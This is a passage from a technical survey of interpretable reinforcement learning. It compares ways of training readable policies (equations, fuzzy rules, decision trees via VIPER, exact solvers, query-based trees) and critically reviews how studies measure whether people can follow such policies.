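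An engineer who gets a disappointing policy should therefore find out whether the class contains nothing better or the search missed it. A neural network with the same inputs and actions shows roughly what return is achievable. If it does much better, the next step is to loosen the size limit and see whether the return rises. Ringer and Tokic trained a tree for a simulated running robot that reached only 56% of the return of the network it copied. They suspect that the limit of 1,024 leaves was the cause. If so, a tree that is already far too large to read would have to grow further. But the search can also be at fault. *SPOT* notes that finding the best policy among decision trees is notoriously difficult.

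## Training a policy of the chosen form

A neural network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so a training algorithm can calculate which small change to each weight would raise the return, make that change and repeat. Readable policies rarely allow this. Moving a decision tree's threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 may not change any action, and a formula can't change gradually from addition to division. The three main workarounds are to score whole candidate policies on a learned model, to train a network first and then train a readable policy to copy it, and to treat building a tree as a reinforcement learning problem of its own.

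### Breeding equations on a learned model

In their 2017 paper, Hein and colleagues search for equations with genetic programming. For cart-pole, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a small neural network for each state variable to 10,000 recorded transitions. Together, the networks predict how the state will change.
2. Generate 1,000 random equations from the state variables, constants between −20 and 20, and operations such as addition, division and "if".
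3. Let each equation control the model for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, and average the returns.
4. Build the next 1,000 equations, mostly out of the best of the present ones.
5. Repeat for 1,000 generations, and keep the best equation found at each complexity score.

Nearly half of each new generation comes from crossover, which swaps parts of two good equations. Suppose that these two have done well:

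push = 5 × (pole angle) + (cart position)

push = (angular speed) − 2 × (cart speed)

Swapping the last term of each gives two new candidates:

push = 5 × (pole angle) + 2 × (cart speed)

push = (angular speed) − (cart position)

Most such offspring are useless, but the scoring removes them. To choose a parent, the algorithm typically draws three equations at random and takes the best, so mediocre equations still have some chance of passing on a useful part.

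Another tenth of the generation consists of good equations with slightly different constants. A constant of 7 typically changes by about 0.7, and the new version enters the generation only if it scores better than the original. The algorithm also simplifies some equations, for instance by replacing 2 + 3 with 5, which lowers their complexity score. The remaining 30% of each generation is new and random. Hein and colleagues found that smaller populations with fewer new random equations often settled too early on poor equations.

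One search tests about a million equations, which takes about 100 billion simulated steps. A real cart would need 79 years to take that many steps. The 10,000 recorded transitions cover just over four minutes of cart-pole time. The search therefore relies very heavily on a small amount of data, and any error in the model has many chances to affect the result.

If an engineer fixes the number of fuzzy rules in advance, only the parameters in the rules are unknown, so a different search is needed. In the 2020 comparison, Hein and colleagues find these parameters by particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate sets through the space of possible values at once. Each candidate moves partly towards the best set it has found so far and partly towards the best its neighbours have found. Candidates are again scored by their average return on the learned model. The version of the fuzzy method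 that selects its own inputs instead builds the rules by genetic programming.

### Eight methods on the same 10,000 transitions

The table lists the average penalties for all eight methods in the 2020 comparison, both on the learned model and on the benchmark's true dynamics. Lower is better.

| Method | Readable? | Learned model | True dynamics | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, particle swarm | Yes | 1.82 | 2.69 | 0.87 |
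| Equations, genetic programming | Yes | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Fuzzy rules, genetic programming | Yes | 1.81 | 2.80 | 0.98 |
| Neural network, particle swarm | No | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | Yes | 2.23 | 3.01 | 0.78 |
| PID controllers tuned by hand | Yes | 2.03 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Online planner | No | 1.25 | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration | No | 2.71 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

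Neural fitted Q iteration trains a network to estimate the return of each action in each state, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The method can work from the records alone, without a model of the system. Here, using only the records failed, with a penalty of 15.5 on the true dynamics. The figures in the table come from using the model to pick the best network produced during training.

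The fairest comparison is between the first and fourth rows, because the same kind of swarm searched for both policies on the same kind of model. The fuzzy rules were 0.14 better than the network. Both figures are averages over ten searches, and the gap is more than four times the standard error of either, so it is probably not due to luck in the search. But all the runs used one batch of records, and the order might be different with another batch.

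The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The equations beat the network by 0.12 on average. If every episode succeeded, the equations brought the cart and pole into the target region about a sixth of a second sooner. But the gap would be the same if the network dropped the pole in about one more episode out of every 240 than the equations did. The average doesn't show which happened, and a plant owner would care much more about the dropped poles.

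The penalties are also for the best policy of each kind, whatever its size. Choosing a simple equation raises the penalty only a little, to 2.73 for the one with four terms. Two fuzzy rules have a penalty of 2.72, but a smaller pair that uses only three of the four inputs has a penalty of 3.30.

The linear quadratic regulator, a textbook method, also does well here. It produces a readable equation without any search, and its penalty is only about 11% higher than that of the best equations. It assumes that the system is roughly linear and that the penalty grows with the square of the error. Cart-pole is nearly linear near the balance point, and learning is more useful for systems that are not.

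### How a search exploits errors in the model

The online planner has by far the lowest penalty on the model and the second highest on the true dynamics. To see how this can happen, suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true penalty of 3, and the model's predictions are typically off by about 0.5 in either direction. The lowest predicted penalty will then be about 1.4. The planner will choose that plan because the model underestimated its penalty the most, even though it is no better than the others.

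The planner in the comparison makes such a choice at every step, and it can choose each force in the plan separately, so it can pick a plan that leads through a small region where the model is wrong. The four-term equation has much less freedom because it uses the same four weights in every state. Changing them to exploit an error in one region would also change the policy everywhere else, usually for the worse. Hein and colleagues gave this explanation in 2017 for the poor results of a network policy, and it seems to fit the planner even better.

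Exploitation doesn't explain all of the increase. The linear quadratic regulator's penalty also rises, by 0.78, even though its weights come from a linear approximation of the system rather than a search on the neural model. So the model probably underestimates penalties by roughly that much for any reasonable policy. Subtracting 0.78 as a rough baseline leaves an increase of 0.05 for the equations, 0.22 for the network and 2.17 for the planner.

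An engineer who has only records can't calculate this increase, because it requires the true dynamics. Ranking the policies on the model is no substitute. That ranking puts the planner first, and it puts the fuzzy rules from genetic programming ahead of the equations and the other fuzzy rules, even though the latter two do better on the true dynamics. A partial check is to hold back some records, fit a second model to them and score the finalists on both models. A policy that does well only on the model used for the search has probably exploited it. This check would miss errors that both models share, which are likely wherever the records contain no data.

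### The industrial benchmark and a real cart

The industrial benchmark is a harder test, with 180 inputs and three controls. A policy consists of one equation for each control. On the learned model, the network policy had a penalty of 165.5. The typical result of ten searches for equations was worse, although one search did slightly better.

On the benchmark itself, however, the equations that Hein and colleagues found had lower penalties than the far more complex network from a complexity score of 11 upwards. A score of 11 shared among three equations leaves fewer than four points each, about enough to subtract one variable from another. On cart-pole, typical equations also did better than the network from a score of 11.

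Hein and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the network to the model's errors. That is plausible, but they used only one network policy for each task. They could also have restrained the network, for example by making it smaller or stopping its training earlier. The results show that a strict size limit can protect a policy from errors in the model, but not that only a readable form can do so.

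Hein and colleagues also tried the method on a physical cart, using transitions a person had produced with a game pad. Two networks predicted the next speeds of the pole and the cart from the last ten time steps, and the pole's angle and the cart's position were then calculated from these speeds by addition. They report that the first equation the search produced balanced the pole.

This is encouraging, because the sensors were cheap and noisy and nobody had to run an untrained controller on the cart. The evidence is thin, though. The group published a video but no penalty, number of trials or result for any other controller on the same cart, so we know that the method can work on hardware, but not how often or how well.

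### Copying a neural network

The second way to train a readable policy is to distill it from an opaque one. Bastani and colleagues train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning, then use it as the teacher for a decision tree, the student.

The simplest version records what the teacher does and fits a tree to the records. It often fails because of distribution shift. In cart-pole, for example, a good network keeps the pole almost upright, so its records contain hardly any examples of a pole leaning at 10 degrees. A tree fitted to these records will make a few mistakes, which let the pole lean further than the network ever did. The tree then has to act in states for which it has no examples, so it makes more mistakes and the pole falls.

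The remedy is to collect examples in the states that the student visits. An earlier algorithm called DAGGER does this, and Bastani and colleagues build on it in theirs, which they call VIPER:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much the choice of action matters there. Draw a training set in which states with high weights appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
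3. Let the tree control the system. Record the states it reaches, and label each with the action that the network would have taken.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

For the video game *Pong*, the algorithm ran for 80 rounds of ten games each. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the algorithm to teams of controllers. Trees trained one at a time may fail to coordinate, so it grows all the trees together, level by level, and predicts for each tree what the others will do.

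The weight of a state s is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return from s onwards if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the return if the controller first takes action a and the network then takes over, so the minimum over a is the return after the worst action. In a cart-pole task with one point per step, the return from a state where the pole is nearly upright might be 100 with the network in control and 99 after one wrong push, which gives a weight of 1. If the pole is already falling, the return might be 90 after the right push but only 5 after the wrong one. The weight is then 85, and this state appears 85 times as often in the training set as the first.

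With two actions, the weight equals the return lost by making a mistake. With more, it equals the return lost by the worst possible mistake, which can exaggerate the importance of a state where the other wrong actions do little harm. For networks that give only a probability for each action and don't estimate returns, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. The weight then measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which need not match how much return a mistake would lose.

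They also use an example to show why counting mistakes is a poor way to judge a copy. A corridor has a prize of 30 behind a door near the left end and a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door and gets nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but gets 29.5.

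### What the guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how much the student can lose:

cost of student ≤ cost of teacher + T × ε + a term that hardly grows with T

Cost is the negative of the return, and T is the number of steps. ε is the average error that the best policy in the class makes on the training states, with each mistake multiplied by the weight of its state. The comparable limit for DAGGER is u × T × ε, but here ε counts all mistakes equally, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost.

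Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the student makes a mistake in 1% of states. In cart-pole, one wrong push can lose all the remaining points, so u can be as high as 200. DAGGER's limit is then 200 × 200 × 0.01, or 400 points, which is useless because there are only 200 points to lose. If the mistakes occur only in states with a weight of 1 or less, the new limit is 200 × 0.01, or 2 points.

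The proof requires a training method that decision trees don't have, so it does not apply to VIPER's trees. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their algorithm is a heuristic. The limit also depends on how well the policy class can imitate the teacher. If no small tree can imitate it closely, ε is large and the guarantee is weak, even when a small tree could perform the task in a different way.

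In practice, the weights make the trees much smaller. These are the smallest trees that reached a given score in *Pong*, where 21 is perfect:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point takes six times as many nodes as reaching a score of 20. The trees can also get far too large to read on harder tasks. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and reached 96% of the network's return.

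### Copying with equations

As an alternative to their own method of direct search, Hein and colleagues recorded the actions of a network policy and used genetic programming to find equations that reproduced them. On mountain car, these copies were about as good as the equations from direct search. On cart-pole, they were worse at almost every complexity score and varied more from run to run. On the industrial benchmark, their performance broke down completely.

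The group concludes that copying is much less suitable than direct search. But its experiments used only states from episodes that the network controlled, and the fit gave errors the same weight in every state. VIPER changes both. The experiments therefore show that simple copying fails, as Bastani and colleagues would have expected. Neither group compared direct search for equations with copying that uses the student's own states.

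A plant that has only records would still have another problem. Without a simulator, the student has to control the learned model in step 3. If the teacher learned on the same model and exploited its errors, the student will learn to exploit them too.

### When a small tree cannot follow its teacher

The best policy a small tree can represent may differ from the best policy overall. Measuring how much performance copying loses as a result requires knowing how well the best small tree performs. Vos and Verwer (2023) calculate this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* for problems whose transition probabilities and rewards are fully known.

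One way to find the best decision tree of a given size is to write the problem as a set of linear equations and inequalities, some of whose unknowns can only be 0 or 1. The unknowns represent which test each node applies, which action each leaf takes, and how often the policy takes each action in each state. The constraints make these frequencies agree with the transition probabilities and require every action to come from the same tree. A standard solver searches for the tree with the highest return. If it finishes, it has also proved that no tree of that size has a higher return.

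One of their 13 test problems is a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, which the learner has to cross without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so a learner that tries to move up may slide left or right instead. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1, a VIPER tree with at most eight leaves scored 0.19. The solver found a tree within the same limit that scored 0.68, although it could not prove within two hours that this was the best.

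A map of the routes shows that the teacher often crosses the right side of the lake, and the VIPER tree uses some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But the tree can't reproduce the moves that lead to that side, so it rarely gets there, and it has too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left side, where it does go. Collecting examples in states the student visits should reduce this waste but doesn't eliminate it, probably because the examples from the teacher's own episodes stay in the data.

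A second weakness is that VIPER fits its trees with a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time, picking whichever helps most at that moment. Vos and Verwer include a problem where the correct action depends on the answers to two questions together, and neither question helps much alone. VIPER scored 0.34 on it, while the solver found a perfect tree in under a minute.

Within two hours, the solver did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems. On tic-tac-toe, the largest, it scored 0.43 to VIPER's 0.80. It proved its tree optimal on seven problems, all with 533 states or fewer. The method can't be used on most machines, because their states are continuous and their transition probabilities are unknown. It is more useful for checking how much performance other methods lose on small problems.

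### Making questions into actions

The third way avoids a teacher altogether. Topin, Milani and colleagues, in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, add the tree's questions to the list of actions, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can decide when to ask and when to act. ("MDP" is short for Markov decision process.)

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) illustrates this with a grid of four cells. The learner can move up, down, left or right. The goal is the bottom right cell, where the learner stays once it arrives and earns 1 point for every further move. The horizontal position x and the vertical position y both run from 0 to 2. A perfect policy needs only one question, whether x is at most 1. If it is, the learner moves right, and otherwise it moves down.

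In the extended problem, the policy doesn't receive the position. It receives only the limits within which the position must lie. Starting from the top left cell, an episode with the perfect tree goes like this:

1. The limits are 0 to 2 for both x and y, so the learner could be anywhere. The policy asks whether x is at most 1.
2. The answer is yes, and the limits for x become 0 to 1. The learner hasn't moved. It receives a fixed reward for asking, which the designer chooses.
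3. The policy moves right. The limits go back to 0 to 2.
4. The policy asks the same question again. This time the answer is no, and the limits for x become 1 to 2.
5. The policy moves down and reaches the goal.

To read off the tree, we start with the widest limits and see which action the policy takes. If the action is a question, it becomes a node, and we follow both answers. If the action is a move, it becomes a leaf. The tree is exactly the policy that the algorithm learned, even if a neural network represented it during training, because there is no copying step in which something could get lost.

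This only works if the policy cannot use the actual position, because otherwise it would not need to make any queries. Topin and colleagues therefore hide the position from the policy, but let a second network use it during training to estimate returns.

They report that on cart-pole, with trees of at most two questions per path, three versions of their method averaged between 198.7 and 200 points out of 200. They also designed a road with potholes, on which a perfect driver scores 50 points. Their best version averaged 49.2 and VIPER about 46.3. Another version averaged 45.4 with trees that used only about one question. Staying in the safe lane all the way scores about 45 and requires no questions, so that version had learned very little.

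### Why this fails on simple tasks

Kohler, Akrour and Preux point out that the extended problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a type that researchers have studied for decades and know to be hard. In such a problem, the policy receives only part of the state. A policy can usually compensate by remembering earlier observations, but a tree can't, because it starts again from the first question after every move. The learner therefore needs a memoryless policy, one that depends only on the present observation. Finding the best memoryless policy that always takes the same action for the same observation is NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems quickly.

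The difficulty arises even with four cells. After every move, the policy receives the same observation, that the learner could be anywhere. The value of moving down at that point depends on which cell the learner is usually in, which depends on the policy itself. Each change to the policy therefore changes the values that the algorithm is trying to estimate. If the learner spends most of its time in the goal cell, moving without asking looks excellent, because every move there earns a point. The algorithm may then settle on always moving down, which leaves a learner that starts on the left stuck there forever.

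Kohler and colleagues found this kind of result when they tried 100 rewards for asking a question, all between 0 and 1, and trained each algorithm 100 times with each reward. The one-question tree is the best tree for all of these rewards, but every algorithm most often produced a tree with no questions, which always makes the same move. In a separate test with a wide range of settings, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best tree in 3% of runs, but it found the best policy in 50% of runs when the policy could use the position.

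They also ran a control experiment on a sorting task in which the next case doesn't depend on the last action. Hiding information causes no such trouble there, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. This supports the explanation that the hidden position causes the failures, rather than trees as such.

The grid experiments may still be somewhat unfair to the original method. They discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 after every question as well as every move, and each question takes up a step in which the learner could have earned a point at the goal. With a reward of 0.5 for asking, the best tree is worth about 74 in the extended problem, while choosing at random between right and down without asking is worth about 98. In the original grid, the tree is worth 99, slightly more than the random policy. Topin and colleagues use a separate discount factor close to 1 for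 questions, which removes part of this distortion.

That can't explain the results on cart-pole, where Kohler and colleagues used no discounting. They tried to reproduce the original experiment with two of its three learning algorithms. With the best settings, these averaged 53 and 139 points out of 200, and many of the trees just repeated one action. A typical tree copied from a network scored 185. For their pothole road, Topin and colleagues describe limiting tree depth by forbidding further questions after a set number. Kohler and colleagues instead tried ending the episode or deducting a point when a policy used too many, which may account for part of the difference. They also did not repeat the version that had scored a perfect 200, which estimates returns from similar remembered situations. Still, a method this sensitive to details is a poor choice for someone who needs a working controller.

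On the grid, there are two possible questions and four possible moves for each of the two leaves, so only 32 trees have exactly one question. A computer could score them all in an instant. Scoring whole policies by their return, as genetic programming does, also avoids the problem of the shifting values, because it doesn't require estimating what a single observation is worth. But trying every tree soon becomes impossible. Vos and Verwer count about 10¹⁰ trees with up to three questions per path for a frozen lake with only 16 squares.

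### Trees trained by gradients

Another approach makes the tree smooth so that the methods for training neural networks apply to it. Each question sends a state partly down both branches instead of down only one. If the question is whether the pole leans right, a small lean to the right might give 62% of the weight to the "yes" branch and 38% to the "no" branch. A slight change to the question's threshold changes these percentages slightly, so an algorithm can calculate which change would raise the return.

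After training, the questions have to become strict again, because a tree in which every state takes every path is hard to follow. A small lean toward "yes" then counts as a full "yes". The strict tree is therefore a different policy from the one the algorithm trained, and it may perform worse. Vos and Verwer tested one such method, published by Silva and colleagues in 2020, on their 13 problems, but left it out of their analysis because it did no better than a random policy.

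More recent methods seem to work better. In their review, Kohler and colleagues write that trees trained this way can perform strongly, and they include the method behind Vos and Verwer's four-leaf cart-pole tree in this group. They also name two drawbacks. The engineer has to choose the tree's shape before training, so the tree may be too small for the task or so large that it needs pruning. Training also often needs extra measures to keep it stable before it can match copying, according to 2025 work by Marton and colleagues. Kohler and colleagues still recommend that researchers focus on copying and fixed-shape trees rather than on making questions into actions.

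### Choosing a method

The choice of method often depends on what an engineer already has. With plant records and no simulator, the natural start is to learn a model from the records and use it to search directly for equations or fuzzy rules. This works best if a short policy is likely to be enough. Copying a network into a tree makes sense when a good network and a trustworthy simulator exist, and when the actions are discrete choices that suit a tree. Comparing the tree's return with the network's also shows how much performance is lost. Training a tree by gradients is worth trying if the copied trees are too large to read, or perform too poorly when kept to a readable size.

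| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search on a learned model | Records that cover the states the policy will reach | Nothing about the real system | The policy exploits errors in the model |
| Copying a network with VIPER | A good network, and a simulator or model for the student to control | A limit on the loss for a related method, but not for trees | The tree spends leaves on behaviour it cannot reproduce |
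| Questions as actions | A simulator and a great many steps | The tree is exactly the policy learned | The tree always takes the same action |
| Trees trained by gradients | A simulator and a tree shape chosen in advance | Nothing once the questions become strict | Training settles on a poor tree, or the strict tree does worse than the smooth one |
| Exact solver | All transition probabilities and rewards | Proof that no better tree of that size exists, if the solver finishes | The solver runs out of time on larger problems |

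## Measuring whether people can follow the policy

To test whether people understand a policy, an engineer needs a task that people who understand it do better than people who don't. Calculating the policy's return and counting its leaves doesn't show whether anyone understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such evaluations into three levels by who does the task and how close it is to real work.

### Three levels of evaluation

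In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, turbine engineers might look for faults in controllers that could go into service. This gives the strongest evidence, because the purpose of the readable form is to help people find faults, but it takes a lot of the experts' time.

In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several such tasks, and we can try them on the four-term cart-pole equation. In our example state, the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right, but the equation gives a small push to the left because the pole is already turning back and the cart is left of the middle.

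- Forward simulation: the person works out what the policy does in this state.
- Counterfactual simulation: the person says what would have to change for the policy to act differently. With everything else the same, the pole would have to lean more than about 0.13 radians before the policy pushed right.
- Forced choice: the person sees this equation next to another policy and picks the one that is easier to understand.

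In a functionally grounded evaluation, a computer calculates a proxy, such as the number of leaves or the complexity score that Hein and colleagues use, and no people are involved. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models or the proxy, for example in experiments with people. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

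Most of the papers on readable policies stop at the third level and do not meet the condition. Hein and colleagues did not check their points against readers. Bastani and colleagues and Topin and colleagues compare trees by number of nodes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their programs on people. All of them could say that their methods are new, but that becomes a weaker excuse as the methods age.

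Researchers could also rely on user studies from other settings. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites older studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. But those studies tested classifiers, which make one decision per case, while an operator may have to follow a controller through hundreds of decisions that affect each other.

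The neighbouring field of temporal logic has the same gap. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what must happen and when, and many researchers present it as a readable way to specify what a robot may do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of interpretability. Three of them cited social science to support the claim, and none had tested it on people other than the authors.

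### Scoring 40,000 policies without people

Kohler and colleagues wanted a proxy that works for every class of policy, so that researchers could compare a tree with an equation or a network. They started from neural networks that others had trained on 16 standard tasks, including cart-pole, simulated robots and Atari video games. They copied these networks into 15 kinds of smaller policy: linear policies, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of tree whose tests combine several variables, and four sizes of small neural network. This gave them about 40,000 policies, including roughly 35,000 for the simple control tasks but only 400 for the Atari games.

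The two scores are based on Lipton's distinction between the work needed to reach one answer and the size of the whole model. They use the time a computer takes to produce one action and the size of the program in bytes as proxies for the effort a person would need to work out a decision by hand and to read the whole program, respectively.

Neither score means much until the policies are in a common form. In practice, a program often obtains its action from a software library in a single line, and all the arithmetic stays hidden in the library. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as a plain program that performs one step after another. Their example is a linear policy for the mountain car, which calculates a score for each of its three actions:

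- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed − 0.63
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × speed + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5, with the car moving right at 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. Someone working this out by hand would have to do the same six multiplications as the rewritten program.

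Without the rewriting, large and small policies of the same class got almost the same scores, presumably because the library's fixed overhead outweighed the arithmetic. Rewriting also makes comparisons between classes fairer. Kohler and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of networks with logical rules because one kind of policy could use fast array operations or a graphics chip while the other ran line by line.

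Among the rewritten programs, trees took less time per action than networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. This makes sense because a tree follows only one path for each decision, though its program has to spell out every branch, while a network uses all its weights every time. Time per action therefore suits an operator asking about one decision, and size in bytes suits an engineer approving the whole controller.

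### What the simpler policies cost in reward

On the simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched the network they imitated, but on the robots and Atari games they fell short on average. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on the simple tasks, and trees tended to earn the most on the Atari games.

No class of policy had the best trade-off between reward and readability on every task. A small network had the best one on the moon-landing task and a tree had the best one on *Pong*, on both of the scores Kohler and colleagues used. Policies for the moon lander could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, while only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved *Pong*. The proposed explanation is that a restricted policy is less able to fit accidental details of its training data. Hein and colleagues give the same explanation for why short equations beat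 their network.

None of the copies solved *Seaquest*, an Atari game with 180 inputs and 18 actions, compared with 20 and 6 for *Pong*. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that readable policies are hard to find when the state has many variables. But their small neural networks failed too, so the result is better evidence about small policies trained by copying than about readable ones. On the industrial benchmark, which also has 180 inputs, the equations that Hein and colleagues found did better than a network while using only a few of the inputs.

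The number of inputs was also the best predictor of how readable a task's policies would be. In a statistical model of the scores, it accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for time and 36% for size. This is partly because a linear policy that uses every input needs more weights when there are more inputs. Such a policy for *Seaquest* needs 180 weights for each of 18 actions, or 3,240 in all, and would take a long time to work through even if most of the weights hardly mattered. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study policies in which most weights are zero.

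### What "agrees with user studies" means

Kohler and colleagues tested no new users, but they report that their scores lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. They mean that the scores reproduce two patterns from older studies of classifiers. In those studies, people found trees easier to understand than equations or networks, and rated models of different sizes differently.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two scores can rank the classes in opposite orders, so one of them will usually match someone's view. Only the time score clearly favours trees over networks. Where the size score favours networks, Kohler and colleagues also count that as a success, because it fits Lipton's remark that a compact network may be easier to grasp than a deep tree. But Lipton only argues for this and reports no experiment.

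The pattern for size has a different problem. One reason given for rewriting the policies is that the scores would otherwise contradict the user studies. Since the studies helped to justify the method, they can't also serve as an independent test of it.

A computer can also multiply 30.830 by 0.03 about as fast as it can check whether 0.03 is greater than zero, while most people need much longer for the multiplication. Replacing "speed" with "x₂" throughout a program would improve its size score by making it slightly shorter, but readers could no longer tell what the variable meant. The scores are probably good enough to separate a tree with four leaves from one with a thousand, but someone choosing between a short equation and a small tree should ask people which is easier to follow.

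### People working out single actions

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports an online questionnaire in which 15 participants each saw three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a simplified neural network. For each policy, they worked out which action it would take in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

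The participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network, and they finished significantly faster with both. Silva and colleagues had made the network easier than a real one by simplifying its weights and removing the functions that squash each neuron's output. When the participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

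This is evidence that people can trace a small tree more quickly than a network. However, Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many answers were correct, and a participant could finish quickly by skipping a question in the tree. The experiment also doesn't compare small trees with large ones, so it can't validate leaf counts as a proxy.

A larger and more recent test has more serious problems. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees to copy networks that play Atari games, then asked 50 people to work out what action one tree would take in four states of *Ms. Pac-Man*. They recorded the answers, response times and trust ratings from 1 to 5. They chart the results without stating an overall accuracy, and conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But every participant saw the same tree, so even perfect answers would not show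 that this method makes policies easier to understand than another method does.

It is also unclear which tree the participants read. The one printed in the paper starts by asking whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the four questions supply values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could take even the first step. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, describes a different tree, with a path that tests features 12, 4 and 2. The second question can be answered with that path:

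1. Feature 12 is 6,893, which is below the threshold of 14,173.
2. Feature 4 is 765, which is below 2,305.
3. Feature 2 is 6,188, which is below 6,695, so the tree takes action 7.

The participants therefore probably saw the earlier tree, although Qian and colleagues say that the questions refer to the new one. The printed version of the new tree is also cut off after three levels, but the returns in the paper are for the full tree, so a reader who learns the printed version learns a different policy from the one that produced those returns.

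The features are also unnamed, like those in the linear equations for *Ms. Pac-Man*, so a participant could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether the tree is steering towards a ghost. Forward simulation measures whether people can carry out the policy's instructions, but to notice that the instructions are bad, people also need to know what they do to the system.

### People judging what a rule allows

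Siu and colleagues set a task closer to approving a controller. Their 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, plus some specialists in formal logic. Each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed a map and a specification, a set of rules that the blue player's plan must obey. The participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

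An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose a specification requires the blue player to reach the flag within 20 steps and never be next to a red player. This specification is invalid, even though it sounds sensible. To win, the blue player must also bring the flag home, but the specification allows a plan in which the player picks up the flag and stays there.

Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that loses. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

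Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they also usually accepted specifications that allowed the blue player to lose, which is a dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. People who knew formal logic scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The form of the rules made no significant difference to how well participants did. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text but did no better with it. This is a problem for measures of interpretability that ask people which form they prefer, as forced choice does.

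In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people judge specifications by having them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". One group simply answered. The other two groups had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". One of these two groups also received feedback on whether its plans obeyed the rules.

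| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and the figures leave out eight people who gave up. All three groups did better than guessing, which would give 50%. The overall figure of 65% does not show an improvement on the 45% in the first experiment, because that experiment offered three answers instead of two.

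The drawings help explain why the extra work achieved so little. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification had usually drawn plans that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to produce good examples, but had not found a bad plan that the rules also allowed. Many of those who correctly rejected an invalid specification supported their answer with a plan that the rules did not allow, so their reason was wrong. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and checking whether the rules would let it.

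A policy such as the four-term equation may well be easier to read than a specification, because it fixes one action in every state, while a specification allows many plans. But an engineer approving a controller faces the same kind of question as these participants, because the controller has to be safe in every state it may reach. Working out the action in five given states is a much easier task, and doing it well is weak evidence that a reader can rule out failures.

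### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow, and one alternative is to have a language model read the policy. Kohler and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis to measure a program's interpretability by having a language model explain it. They did not use this measure because querying a language model is too inefficient for experiments with tens of thousands of policies.

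In such a test, one model could describe a policy in words, and a second model could predict the policy's actions from the description alone. If the predictions are right in states that the description does not mention, the description must contain most of what matters about the policy. If the description is also short, that would suggest the policy follows some idea that people could grasp too.

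The score would depend on the model as well as the policy, though. A model that is good at tracing programs could follow a tree with thousands of nodes, too many for an engineer to read through. As models improve, the same tree would score better without becoming any easier for people to follow. A model may also describe the standard solution to cart-pole from its training data instead of the policy it was given. Experimenters could check for this by planting a fault in the policy and seeing whether it appears in the description.

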